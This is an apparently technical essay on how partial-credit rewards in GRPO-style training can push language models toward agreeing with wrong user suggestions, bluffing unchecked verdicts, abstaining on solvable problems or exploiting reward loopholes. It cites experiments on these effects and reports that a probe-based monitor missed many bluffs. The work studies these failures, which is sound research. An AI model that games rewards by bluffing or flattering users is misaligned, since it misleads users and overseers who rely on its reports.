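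In many decisions, people want such a bias. Elkan discusses a published German loan dataset with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults and 1 for turning away someone who would have repaid. At those costs, the bank should refuse any applicant whose chance of default is above one in six, including one who is 80% likely to repay. Elkan objects that the table measures costs from inconsistent baselines. Refusing an applicant leaves the bank's money unchanged whether or not they would have repaid, so both refusals should cost the same. Subtracting 1 from both entries for applicants who would repay fixes this, so that refusing them costs 0 and lending to them costs −1. This only alters g(y), so no decision changes.

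Gneiting cites textbook authors who could hardly think of an application in which all errors are equally serious. That is a fair objection to using the binary reward for everything, but it applies better to actions than to answers. A bank that refuses a loan isn't asserting that the applicant will default. If a model answers "Neptune", though, the user will naturally take it as the model's best guess, and can't know that the grader gave double the reward for that answer.

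### Are small credits harmless?

A credit of 0.1 can change which answer has the highest expected reward only when the model is nearly undecided. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn anything from 0 to c, in any pattern. The most probable answer, with probability p, earns at least p on average. A rival with probability r earns at most r + c(1 − r) on average. The rival can earn more only if p − r is less than c(1 − r), which is impossible when the most probable answer leads every rival by c or more.

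A credit of 0.1 affects only questions on which the model's two most probable answers are within 10 percentage points of each other, and it lowers accuracy on those questions by less than 10 points. If 8% of a model's questions are that close, its overall accuracy falls by less than 0.8 points.

Something other than accuracy also changes. Suppose a well-calibrated model's beliefs are spread evenly over the triangle, the user always suggests B, and the model always gives the answer with the highest expected reward.

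| Credit for B when wrong | How often the model answers B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 61.1% |
| 0.1 | 37.6% | 61.0% |
| 0.25 | 45.7% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 53.7% |

At a credit of 0.1, agreement with the user rises by more than four points and accuracy falls by about a tenth of a point. At 0.25, agreement rises by 12 points and accuracy falls by about one point. At small credits, the model switches only between nearly tied answers, so accuracy falls little. But every switch is towards agreeing with the user, and a developer who tracks only accuracy could easily overlook this.

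An even spread is only a convenient assumption. A model that knows a subject well will have most of its beliefs near the corners, where a small credit changes nothing. On hard questions, more of its beliefs will lie near the centre, so a credit that is harmless on an easy set of questions can do noticeable damage on a difficult one. The limit also depends on the total credit a wrong answer can receive. For example, a wrong answer that meets ten criteria worth 0.05 each receives a credit of 0.5.

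### Credit for closeness

The rule that all wrong answers must receive the same reward seems odd when the answers are numbers. If the correct answer is 21, 20 seems much better than 10, and many graders give it a higher reward.

In a simple case from Ramaswamy and Agarwal, the penalty is the distance between the predicted and the true rating. With ratings of one, two or three stars, this is equivalent to a reward of 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for missing by one star and 0 for missing by two. The middle rating has the highest expected reward unless one of the extremes has a probability above 1/2. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.4 to one star, 0.2 to two and 0.4 to three should answer "two", because its expected reward is 0.6, against 0.5 for either of the others, even though two stars is the least likely rating.

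In this scheme the middle rating earns 0.5 whenever it is wrong, just like the suggested answer in the planet example. But its region covers half the triangle instead of two thirds, because the extreme ratings also earn 0.5 when two stars is correct. In the planet example, the other answers earn no partial credit when the suggested answer is correct.

For numerical questions, the answer with the highest expected reward depends on how the grader measures closeness. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to 10, 30% to 20 and 30% to 21.

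| Answer | Chance of exact match | Average error | Average squared error | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 6.3 | 66.3 | 31% |
| 16.3 | 0% | 5.0 | 26.6 | 37% |
| 20 | 30% | 4.3 | 40.3 | 41% |

If only an exact match earns a reward, the best answer is the most probable value, here 10. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) shows this for any set of discrete possibilities. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the corresponding results for the usual measures of error. If the penalty equals the absolute error, the best answer is the median, here 20. A small step up brings the answer closer to every value above it and further from every value below, so it lowers the expected penalty as long as more than half the probability lies above. If the penalty equals the squared error, the best answer is the mean, here 16.3. A small step towards a value then reduces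 its penalty in proportion to its distance, so the expected penalty is lowest where the probability-weighted distances above and below are equal, which is at the mean.

The model assigns zero probability to 16.3, but that answer still has the highest expected reward under squared error. More training on that reward would not correct this unless the model learned something new about the quantity.

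A penalty for percentage error also favours 10, but for a different reason. A positive answer that is too low is always off by less than 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount, so the penalty favours lower answers.

Credit in bands can favour a less probable answer when another plausible answer is close to it. The numerical reward described earlier, once rescaled, gives about 0.53 for a wrong number within 10% of the truth. The answer 20 then has an expected reward of 0.46, with 0.3 from the chance that it is exactly right and 0.16 from the chance that the truth is 21. The answer 10 is more likely to be right, but its expected reward is 0.40.

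Answers with several parts can cause the same problem even when they aren't numerical. Suppose a model must identify which of three drugs are safe with alcohol. It assigns probability 1 to exactly two being safe, and one third to each possible pair. The grader gives one third of a point for each drug classified correctly. Naming a pair scores 1 with probability one third and 1/3 otherwise, for an average of 5/9, or about 0.56. Answering that all three are safe always gets two right and scores about 0.67. The answer with the highest average score is again one to which the model assigns zero probability, and here it is dangerous because it calls an unsafe drug safe. An all-or-nothing reward would give an average of 1/3 for naming a pair and 0 for "all three".

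### When the median or the mean is the better answer

Credit for closeness is right when the user's loss grows with the size of the error. Someone who asks how long a drive will take has little use for the most probable minute. If the quantity is continuous, a model would almost never receive a reward for an exact match. Gneiting cites a proof that no loss function makes the most probable value the best forecast in that setting.

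The median suits a user for whom an error of 20 minutes is twice as bad as an error of 10, while the mean suits one who will add up many estimates. Suppose a builder has 100 repair jobs and the numbers in the example are the hours each might take. Adding up the most probable times gives 1,000 hours and adding up the medians gives 2,000, but the total should be near 1,630, the sum of the means. The most useful estimate the model could give for each job is therefore 16.3 hours, even though no single job will take exactly that long.

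Other users need neither, such as a baker for whom running out of bread costs three times as much per loaf as having some left over. The baker should prepare for the 75th percentile of demand, which is 21 in the example. Gneiting shows that a suitably lopsided penalty can make any chosen percentile the best answer.

None of this justifies closeness credit on a question with one exact answer, such as a sum or the number of ways to seat eight guests. If the correct answer is 21, 20 is no more useful than 10, and a user who reads "20" will assume the model considers 20 the most probable answer.

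Mismatches of this kind can make a well-informed forecaster score worse than an ignorant one. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the price and forecast its true mean each day, while the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05 and the "optimist" always forecast 5. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist had the lowest error relative to the forecast. A fourth forecaster, who had the statistician's knowledge and chose the best forecast for each measure, had an absolute error of 0.86.

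Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a forecast should either disclose the scoring formula in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean, and score it with a formula suited to that quantity. In reinforcement learning, the model gradually learns from the reward which answers score well, whether or not the prompt mentions the formula. A model prompted for "the answer" but graded by squared error will learn to give averages without calling them averages. If the prompt were for "the expected number of hours", 16.3 would be an honest reply.

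Often the designer doesn't know which of these the user needs. Elkan recommends training a classifier to estimate probabilities and then computing the best decision from them, so that the costs can change without retraining. In the 2017 paper, Gneiting also suggests working with probabilities instead of single answers. A user who learned that the quantity is 10 with probability 40% and about 20 with probability 60% could choose among 10, 16.3, 20 and 21, so the designer wouldn't have to build that choice into the grader.

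## How group-based training weighs partial credit

Training only samples a few answers, compares their rewards and adjusts some probabilities. The deference threshold compares average rewards, as though the model could calculate them and choose the answer with the highest. The trained model may not end up favoring that answer.

Partial credit should not matter in the long run when a model trains on a single question. The correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong suggested answer earns only c, so a model trained only on the planet question would settle on the correct answer, C, for any c below 1, as long as it sometimes sampled C. Deferring to the user becomes worthwhile because the model must answer many questions without knowing the correct answers. An update that makes it more likely to accept a suggestion on one question also makes it more likely to do so on similar questions, including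 those where the user is wrong.

Sampling can also leave a group without any correct answers. If the model answers a hard question correctly 2% of the time, a group of eight samples contains no correct answer about 85% of the time (0.98⁸). In those groups, no answer receives a reward higher than the partial credit, c.

### One training step

Take a group of n samples in which k are correct, m give the suggested answer (which is wrong) and the rest are other wrong answers. The group's average reward is (k + mc)/n. If the advantage is simply the reward minus this average, which is called mean-centring, training makes the suggested answer more probable whenever c is above the average. That condition simplifies to

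k < c(n − m).

Training reinforces the wrong suggestion as long as the fraction of the other samples that are correct is less than c, the partial credit the suggestion earns. With eight samples, two of which give the suggested answer, and a credit of 0.5, training reinforces the suggestion if fewer than three of the other six samples are correct.

| Correct samples | Group average | Advantage of a correct answer | Of the suggested answer | Of another wrong answer |
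|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | – | +0.375 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | +0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | +0.625 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.625 | +0.375 | −0.125 | −0.625 |

When a group contains one or two correct samples, training makes both the correct answer and the wrong suggestion more likely, and all other answers less likely. It makes the wrong suggestion less likely only when the group contains at least four correct samples. Under a binary reward, one correct sample would be enough to make the wrong suggestion less likely.

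The condition resembles the threshold for a suggestion the model knows is wrong, where deferring has the higher expected reward if q is below c. Here, the frequency of correct answers among the other samples replaces the model's confidence.

Bottman and Oblomkov worked out what such steps add up to on average. Let h be the probability that the model defers. The deferring samples in a group then have a total expected advantage of

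(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (average reward for deferring − average reward for the own answer).

For a set of questions that look alike to the model, the last bracket is s + c(1 − s) − q. Mean-centred training therefore pushes towards deferring exactly when q is below the deference threshold, s + c(1 − s), so the simple calculation is still correct on this point.

The simple calculation does not include the factor h(1 − h). This factor is 0.25 when the model defers half the time and about 0.01 when it defers 99% of the time, because nearly all groups then contain only deferring answers, leaving no different answers to compare. Once a model has formed a habit of deferring, training is therefore slow to undo it, even if a developer later removes the credit.

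### When the correct answer is rare

Suppose that on a hard question the model gives the wrong suggestion 30% of the time and the correct answer 2% of the time, and divides the other 68% evenly among ten other wrong answers. If the suggestion earns a credit of 0.5, the average reward is 0.17. The correct answer then has an advantage of 0.83, and the suggestion has an advantage of 0.33.

In a simple model where every answer has its own adjustable score, each score grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. This rate is about 0.017 for the correct answer and 0.099 for the suggestion, so the suggestion's score rises about six times as fast. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the correct answer at first becomes less probable, even though it has the largest advantage.

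Sampling makes this worse. If the probability of the suggested answer rises to 90% and the probabilities of the other answers shrink in proportion, the correct answer falls below 0.3%, and 98% of groups of eight samples will not include it.

More samples would help with that but would not remove the problem. Shang and colleagues proved that a mediocre answer can delay training even when every answer contributes to each update, whether or not the model samples it. The delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out improbable enough compared with the mediocre one. In a demonstration, they set the reward to 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others. The model first moved nearly all its probability to the mediocre answer and then stalled there. When they cut the mediocre answer's reward to −1 as well, the model moved directly to the best answer.

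The length of such a delay also depends on settings that an expected-reward calculation leaves out. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming tasks with loopholes that let a model earn reward by cheating. Among runs that started from the same model, changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of samples per problem (the group size) changed when cheating took over, defined as the point where half of all samples cheated. Cheating took over earlier with larger groups. At a 2% success rate, a group of 64 has a 27% chance of containing no correct answer, against 85% for a group of eight, but a larger group is also more likely to contain a shortcut that earns reward.

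### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO in its original form divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This removes most of the difference between a small credit and a large one.

He and colleagues give the formula for a group with only two reward values. If a fraction ρ of the samples earns the higher reward, the advantages are

√((1 − ρ)/ρ) for the higher reward and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the lower.

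The rewards themselves do not appear. The gap between them scales both the advantages and the standard deviation, so it cancels.

Suppose two of eight samples give the wrong suggestion and earn c, while the other six earn nothing. Then ρ is 0.25, and the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. They would be the same for a credit of 0.1, a credit of 0.5 or a full reward of 1. Without the division, a credit of 0.1 gives advantages of +0.075 and −0.025. The division has multiplied the push towards the wrong suggestion by 23. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails only for credits about as small as that constant.)

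The division moves the threshold by changing how much each group counts. It never turns a positive advantage into a negative one within a group.

Consider a set of questions that look alike to the model. On each question it gives either its own answer, always the same one, or the suggested answer. Its own answer is correct on a fraction q of the questions, the suggested answer on a fraction s, and neither on the rest. Every group that contains both answers then has exactly two reward values:

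- Where the own answer is correct, the rewards are 1 and c, and training pushes towards the own answer.
- Where the suggestion is correct, the rewards are 1 and 0, and training pushes towards deferring.
- Where neither is correct, the rewards are c and 0, and training again pushes towards deferring.

Under mean-centring, these pushes are proportional to the gaps 1 − c, 1 and c, and their sum gives the familiar threshold. After the division, all three count equally. The pushes towards the model's own answer and towards deferring then have weights q and 1 − q, so training favours deferring whenever q is below one half, regardless of the amount of partial credit.

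| Credit c | Threshold with mean-centring (s = 0.2) | Threshold with division (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The jump between the first two rows shows that, with the division, a small credit can matter even when the model's two best answers are not nearly tied, contrary to the earlier claim. If a model assigns 0.45 to its own answer and 0.2 to the suggestion, a credit of 0.01 pushes it towards the suggestion. When the credit is large, the division instead helps the model keep its own answer. At a credit of 0.75, a model with a confidence of 0.6 would defer under mean-centring but not with the division.

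Bottman and Oblomkov computed a shift of this kind from a real model's success rates. On their logic task, the model succeeded in 77% of its honest attempts. Under mean-centring, training favours bluffing once the reward for a bluff exceeds about 77% of the reward for a success. They calculated that with the division, this would happen only when the two rewards are equal. The prediction fits the rule of one half, since 77% is well above half, but they trained only with mean-centring and have not tested it. They also cite work on abstention in which the division moved the threshold for answering to one half.

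How far this applies depends on how many different reward values a typical group contains. When a group contains a correct answer, a wrong suggestion and another wrong answer, the size of the credit matters again. In training by He and colleagues, groups with three values were rare and became rarer, and the researchers dropped the division so that their reward sizes would have an effect. By contrast, in a programming study by Li and colleagues, where the reward was the share of tests passed, 77.5% of the groups with any spread had three or more values. The rule of one half should therefore be a better guide to short answers with a flat credit than to programs with many tests.

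The division is also useful because it strengthens rare successes. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when one answer in a group of eight is correct, leaving out the division shrinks the advantage nearly threefold, and in groups of 64 to 128 by up to about tenfold. The boost helps if a developer wants a model to learn quickly from its first correct answer, but a wrong answer gets the same boost if it is the only one in its group to earn credit.

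Some popular variants of GRPO differ mainly in how they handle the standard deviation of a group's rewards. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO omits the division, and DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update.

DAPO discards groups whose samples all have the same result. With partial credit, which groups it discards depends on whether the filter compares rewards or correctness. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) examines groups in which every answer is wrong but some receive more reward than others. A filter that compares rewards keeps such a group, and training then reinforces the wrong answer with the highest reward. The paper calls this a phantom advantage. A filter that compares correctness, as in the official DAPO scripts, discards the whole group. The paper traces the idea to a search agent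 whose answers shrank from about 24 characters to about 7 under a hand-tuned reward, and it reproduces the effect with a length penalty, which gives the shortest wrong answer the highest reward.

A correctness filter would help considerably with suggested answers. In a group of eight with at least one correct sample, a wrong suggestion can have a positive advantage only if the credit exceeds 1/7, so the filter prevents any smaller credit from reinforcing it. In the idealised set of questions above, combining the filter with the division restores the honest threshold, because the filter removes exactly the groups where neither answer is correct, but those are also the groups for which designers introduced partial credit.

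### Constraints, test cases and counterexamples

Experiments with partial credit bear out parts of this arithmetic, although none of the three below pays for agreeing with a user.

In Shang and colleagues' experiment, each response had to meet two requirements, such as starting with a verb. The model sometimes learned only the easier requirement when it earned half credit for each, but it could learn both when it was rewarded only for meeting both.

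Bottman and Oblomkov's formula suggests why. Suppose the model meets the easy requirement 60% of the time and the hard one 4% of the time, independently. With half credit for each, meeting either one raises the reward by 0.5, so the push is proportional to 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 for the easy requirement and 0.04 × 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.019 for the hard one. With the all-or-nothing reward, meeting one requirement helps only if the response also meets the other, so the push is proportional to 0.24 × 0.04 = 0.010 for the easy requirement and 0.038 × 0.6 = 0.023 for the hard one. Half credit therefore pushes about six times as hard on the easy requirement as on the hard one, while the all-or-nothing reward favors the hard one by more than two to one.

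The imbalance did not always cause problems. Shang and colleagues also found pairs in which one requirement started out much easier, yet the model quickly learned both with half credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward. How hard a requirement is to learn evidently depends on more than the starting probabilities.

Partial credit for code gave the model more feedback but did not help it solve more problems. Li and colleagues trained on 3,521 programming problems with 16 samples for each. In their main comparison, the model trained on the share of tests passed and the one trained on the binary reward had the same outcome on 97% of the training problems, with both solving 2,650 and both failing 774. Each solved about 50 that the other did not, so partial credit did not make a new class of problems solvable. Another model, Qwen3-4B, solved 44.2% of test problems on a single try when trained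 with partial credit, compared with 46.4% when trained with the binary reward.

To find out why, the team took 392 problems for which a group contained no correct program, ran one small training step on each group, and measured whether a known correct solution became more probable. With the share-of-tests reward, that solution's probability hardly changed. When they added a reworded correct solution to the group, the same kind of step made the known solution noticeably more probable.

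The partly successful programs pushed training in different directions. On one problem, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while a program with the right approach and a small logical error scored lower. A language model judged whether each failed program needed a small repair or took a fundamentally wrong approach. Both kinds appeared on 318 of the problems, and on 116 of these the best-scoring program with a wrong approach beat the best-scoring repairable one. On 225 of the 392 problems, at least one program with a wrong approach had a positive advantage while at least one repairable program had a negative one. These counts depend on the judge's labels and on a single early stage of training, but they agree with the probe, which did not use the labels.

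In the same study, partial credit sped up early learning much more under GRPO than under a similar method that compares each sample with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues think the division may amplify the advantages of partly correct programs while fully correct ones are scarce, as one would expect from the two-value formula.

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) report the clearest damage in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to disprove false mathematical statements, each made by deleting one hypothesis from a true theorem. The model had to give a counterexample, meaning an object that satisfies the remaining hypotheses but not the conclusion, or answer "NONE". A program checked each condition separately.

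| Outcome | Partial-credit reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexample | 1.00 | 1 |
| Meets every hypothesis, but the conclusion also holds | 0.35 | 0 |
| "NONE" | −0.20 | 0 |

After training, the two versions were about equally good at the task. Averaged over four runs, the partial-credit version disproved 49% of unseen false statements and the sparse version 46%, against 30% for the original model. The team then showed both versions 347 true theorems in the same prompt format. The sparse version recognised 66% of them as true and the partial-credit version 33%. On the false statements, the sparse version answered "NONE" 10% of the time and the partial-credit version 2%.

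This could happen even within a single group. Suppose three of four samples are objects that meet every hypothesis but disprove nothing, and the fourth is "NONE". With partial credit, the average reward is about 0.21, so each failed attempt has an advantage of +0.14 and "NONE" has an advantage of −0.41. The model learns to offer an object regardless of the statement. With the sparse reward, all four samples receive zero, so the group provides no training signal and the model can still answer "NONE".

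Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference to the credit for satisfying hypotheses, but that seems too narrow, because their partial-credit reward also subtracts 0.30 for answering "NONE" and the sparse one does not. Of the 0.55 that separates a well-formed failure from "NONE", 0.30 comes from that penalty and at most 0.25 from the hypotheses. A run with the credit but without the penalty would have separated the two effects. The difference also depended on the prompt. When the team asked outright whether each theorem was true or false, the sparse version led by only 4 points on average and was behind in one of the four runs.

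### Where partial credit earns its place

None of this addresses the original argument for partial credit, that a model cannot learn from successes it never has. Even Shang and colleagues, whose theorem is the strongest case against rewarding mediocre answers, acknowledge that partial credit can help. They cite the programming puzzles of Sun and colleagues, which a model learned to solve only after a warm-up on partial credit.

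Designers often set partial credit after looking at how their model fails. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) found that many failed programs crashed or printed nothing. Its reward therefore rises to 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing any output, and the last 0.4 depends on the tests passed. A program that prints nonsense still earns 0.6, so mean-centred training will keep reinforcing such programs until the group's average reward reaches 0.6.

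*AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to turn descriptions of programs into executable checks, gives less partial credit. Its credits run from 0.1 for output that does not compile to 0.5 for a correct but slow implementation. It also closes some loopholes that staged credit opens. One would let a model asked to repair a failed attempt return it unchanged and keep the credit for every stage the attempt had already passed. *AuXSpec* also scales advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group, which should preserve the difference between credits of 0.1 and 0.5.

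Whether partial credit leads a model to the correct answer depends on how the credited answer relates to the correct one. In Shang and colleagues' analysis, if two answers share features, so that making one more probable does the same for the other, a mediocre answer need not keep the model from learning the best one. If their features oppose each other, the model takes longer to reach the best answer and may never reach it.

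A program that runs is usually closer to a correct program than one that crashes, because every correct program has to run. But on the planet question, learning to say "Saturn" when the user says "Saturn" brings a model no closer to "Jupiter", and moves it further away if what it learns is to agree with the user. Partial credit also does little to help exploration on multiple-choice questions, because even a model that guesses at random among four options will include the correct one in 90% of groups of eight answers.

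## Experiments that pay for a verdict nobody can check

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the deference threshold directly in three settings. They gave a fixed reward for a false answer, varied its size, and recorded the reward at which a model started to prefer that answer. In two of the settings, the false answer is a claim that the grader never checks, such as "this program is correct". No user suggests the claim, but the model still has to choose between a certain reward and an honest attempt that may fail.

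### The tasks and the payments

The programming task reverses the roles in the earlier example of Chow's rule. The model receives a reward of r for answering BUGGY with a working counterexample and b for answering CORRECT, which is a bluff if the program is buggy. For example, one Python function correctly returns the nth term of an arithmetic progression, a + (n − 1)d, while a buggy copy returns a + (n − 2)d. With a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the original returns 9 and the copy returns 7, so a program can confirm the bug.

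Hidden tests would have exposed all of these bugs. The researchers left those tests out of the reward so that each buggy program would represent one whose bug a real test suite would miss.

The main task uses Datalog, a simple logic language. A puzzle might give statements 1 and 2 as facts, add the rules "1 and 2 imply 3" and "3 implies 4", and ask whether 4 follows. It does, but it would not if the second rule were "6 implies 4". The model answers DERIVABLE with a proof or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that follows, and a program can check either one. A valid proof scores 1 and a valid list scores r. The researchers deliberately gave a reward b, set at 0.6, for answering DERIVABLE without a valid proof, so the model can get 0.6 by bluffing on an underivable puzzle.

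In the third task, school mathematics, the model earns the guaranteed reward by answering "I don't know". A wrong answer loses λ, as in the abstention reward that He and colleagues analyse, so b/r equals λ/(1 + λ). Collapse here means answering "I don't know" to problems the model could solve.

The models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Training used mean-centred GRPO with eight samples per prompt. Most runs lasted 100 or 160 steps, and the code runs lasted between 30 and 200.

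### Where honesty broke down

By Chow's rule, honesty should survive when p, the share of the model's attempts that the checker accepts, is greater than c = b/r, or equivalently when pr/b is above 1. The researchers measured p before reinforcement learning began, so they could predict the outcome for each model without fitting any constants.

They counted a run as surviving if the model ended at least 60% honest and as collapsed if it ended at most 20% honest. Honesty is the share of buggy programs, or underivable puzzles, on which the model gives the true verdict. For mathematics, it is the share of problems the model answers. For each condition, the table shows the nearest ratio at which every run collapsed and the nearest at which every run survived.

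| Condition | p before training | Collapsed at pr/b | Survived at pr/b | The same two points as c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.97 and 0.81 |
| The same, after practice | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.43 and 0.78 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.83 and 0.62 |
| The same, after practice | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 | none and 0.72 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.74 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 0.77 and 0.37 |
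| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.71 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 0.74 and 0.35 |
| School mathematics | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 and 0.75 |

"Practice" was an earlier phase of training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists, which raised p. (A c of 1.43 means that the bluff earned more than a verified answer.)

No run above 1 ended in collapse in any condition. Four of the six complete brackets contain 1, and the other two lie just below it. The results fit the prediction well, but some brackets are too wide to test it strictly. For example, any predicted value between 0.95 and 2.00 would fit the code results.

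The practised models provide better evidence, because p changed while the rewards stayed the same. At a c of 0.72, the three-level model survived in none of three runs before practice and in all three after it. But the practised model had also settled on its answers to the derivable puzzles, which matters too.

### A checker lets the model improve in time

The comparison treats p as fixed, but training can raise it. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov used a control they call the lottery. It gave a reward of r for an honest verdict at random, with probability equal to the starting p, whether or not the model's evidence was valid. The lottery and the checker offered the same average reward at the start, but only the checker rewarded the model for getting better at producing evidence.

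Each reward had four training runs of 160 steps at a ratio of 0.95 on the two-level puzzles, where c is 0.81. With the checker, honesty fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. With the lottery, honesty ended at 1% or below in all four runs.

Below the threshold, a bluff earns more reward on average than an attempt in the same group, so attempts become rarer. Meanwhile, the checker makes the remaining attempts better. In the four checked runs, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, passing the 0.81 needed for honesty to earn more than bluffing. The researchers describe a race in which honesty recovers if p passes that level before attempts disappear.

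A model could also raise its success rate by attempting only the easy puzzles. Late in the checked runs, the success rate on attempted puzzles was 12 points higher than the starting model's. Choosing easier puzzles explained about 1 point of that gap, and real improvement explained about 11.

In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine checked runs, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. Close to the threshold, the outcome depends partly on chance. At 0.93, two checked runs looked alike for 30 steps, but after 100 steps one was 76% honest and the other 35%.

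The researchers also simulated the race and recorded the forecast before running the three-level model at 0.92. The simulation gave each checked run a 4–13% chance of surviving 160 steps and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, though they ended 20–47% honest, while the lottery runs ended at most 0.2% honest. Three failures are weak support for a forecast of near-certain failure, but the simulation also predicted the gap between the two rewards.

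The race only modestly widens the range of safe rewards. On the two-level puzzles, it moved the threshold from 1 to somewhere between 0.80 and 0.95.

### Why honesty falls before it rises

The models in some runs above the threshold also bluffed more at first. With a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coding model classified 66% of buggy programs as buggy before training, 26% after ten steps and none after thirty. By step 100 the rate was back up to 39%. Phi's rate fell from 65% to 7%, then rose to 49% by step 200.

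The cause is the correct programs, which made up half of the training set. The right verdict for these is CORRECT, and BUGGY gets no reward. Training on them makes the model more likely to answer CORRECT, even on buggy programs.

Suppose a model is equally undecided about equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, and whatever it learns from one kind carries over fully to the other. Each buggy program pushes it towards BUGGY in proportion to pr − b, and each correct program pushes it towards CORRECT in proportion to b, so it moves towards BUGGY overall only if pr is more than 2b. Comparing average rewards gives the same condition for a model that cannot tell the two kinds apart. BUGGY earns r only when the program is buggy and the counterexample works, for an average of pr/2, while CORRECT earns an average of b.

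More generally, let h be the probability that the model answers CORRECT on a program, and let W be the sum of h(1 − h) over all programs of one kind. On code, honesty rises at a given step when

pr/b > 1 + γ × W(correct)/W(buggy),

where γ measures how much of the push from correct programs reaches the buggy ones, and p gives more weight to programs on which the model is undecided. Bottman and Oblomkov measured γ from the models' gradients, the directions in which training changes their parameters. It was 0.89 for the Qwen model and 0.99 for Phi. In terms of the ordinary p, honesty should rise from the start only when pr/b is above about 2.1.

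As the model's confidence in the correct programs approaches 1, h(1 − h) shrinks towards zero for them and their push fades. The condition then returns to pr/b > 1. A run with pr/b between 1 and 2.1 should therefore fall and later recover, as long as some attempts remain.

Honesty dipped less on the two-level puzzles. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, it fell from 99% to 84–94%, then recovered to 94–98%. The formula predicts the direction of each step, but the timing also depends on momentum, because the optimiser keeps following recent gradients for a while. Even with momentum included, the predicted turn came four to eight steps before the actual one.

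The researchers then removed the correct programs from training. After ten steps, the Qwen model called 92% of buggy programs buggy, so the dip disappeared. But after thirty steps, it called every correct program buggy too.

### Rewarding the honest verdict too much

What the model learns from buggy programs also carries over to correct ones. If the reward for finding bugs is too high, the gradient from buggy programs outweighs the gradient from correct ones, and the model starts reporting bugs that don't exist. Based on the measured gradients, the limit is a reward ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2 for both code models.

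| | Qwen, correct programs called correct | Phi, correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 74% |
| Ratio of 2, after 100 steps | 79% | 78% |
| Ratio of 3, after 100 steps | 45% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models called 93% and 87% of buggy programs buggy. A developer who tested only on buggy programs would have chosen this reward, although it made the models misjudge roughly half of the correct programs.

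The ceiling is barely above the ratio at which the initial dip disappears, so on code, almost no ratio lets honesty rise from the first step without also producing false alarms. These runs do not separate the two predictions, because both points lie between the tested ratios of 2 and 3, and each model was run only once at each ratio.

### Generous, then cut

Both the race and the dip suggest training in two phases. The designer starts with a ratio above the target, so that the model improves and settles on the questions where the unchecked verdict is right. The ratio can drop to its target once the model's success rate is high enough to keep pr/b above 1 there.

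In the two-level logic task, the researchers trained the model at a ratio of 3 for 100 steps and then cut the ratio to 0.95. The model stayed 89–99% honest for the next 100 steps, without the deep dip in honesty seen in runs that started at 0.95. On the three-level puzzles, models with prior practice stayed at least 67% honest in three runs, while the model without it was 20–47% honest at the same reward setting.

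When the generous phase used the lottery instead, p did not improve. After the cut, honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%, so the checker mattered in this phase too.

"Generous" here means generous to verified answers. The two-level run started with partial credit c at 0.26 and later raised it to 0.81. This is the reverse of the warm-ups used for hard programming problems, which begin with partial credit and then remove it. A designer who can keep c low doesn't need this schedule, but it is useful when a later stage of training must rely on a grader that often rewards false claims.

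### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that calls every puzzle derivable might have lost the ability to tell which ones are. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe before reinforcement learning. The probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models from the two-level task.

In randomly chosen pairs of one derivable and one underivable puzzle, the probe scored the derivable one higher 92–99% of the time. The models still contained information about which puzzles were derivable, although they almost never reported it.

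However, the probe's scores had shifted, and at its original cut-off it classified 55–98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, in agreement with the models' false answers. A monitor using that cut-off would have missed many of the bluffs. A probe also shows only that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it or would assert it under another prompt.

### From unchecked verdicts to suggested answers

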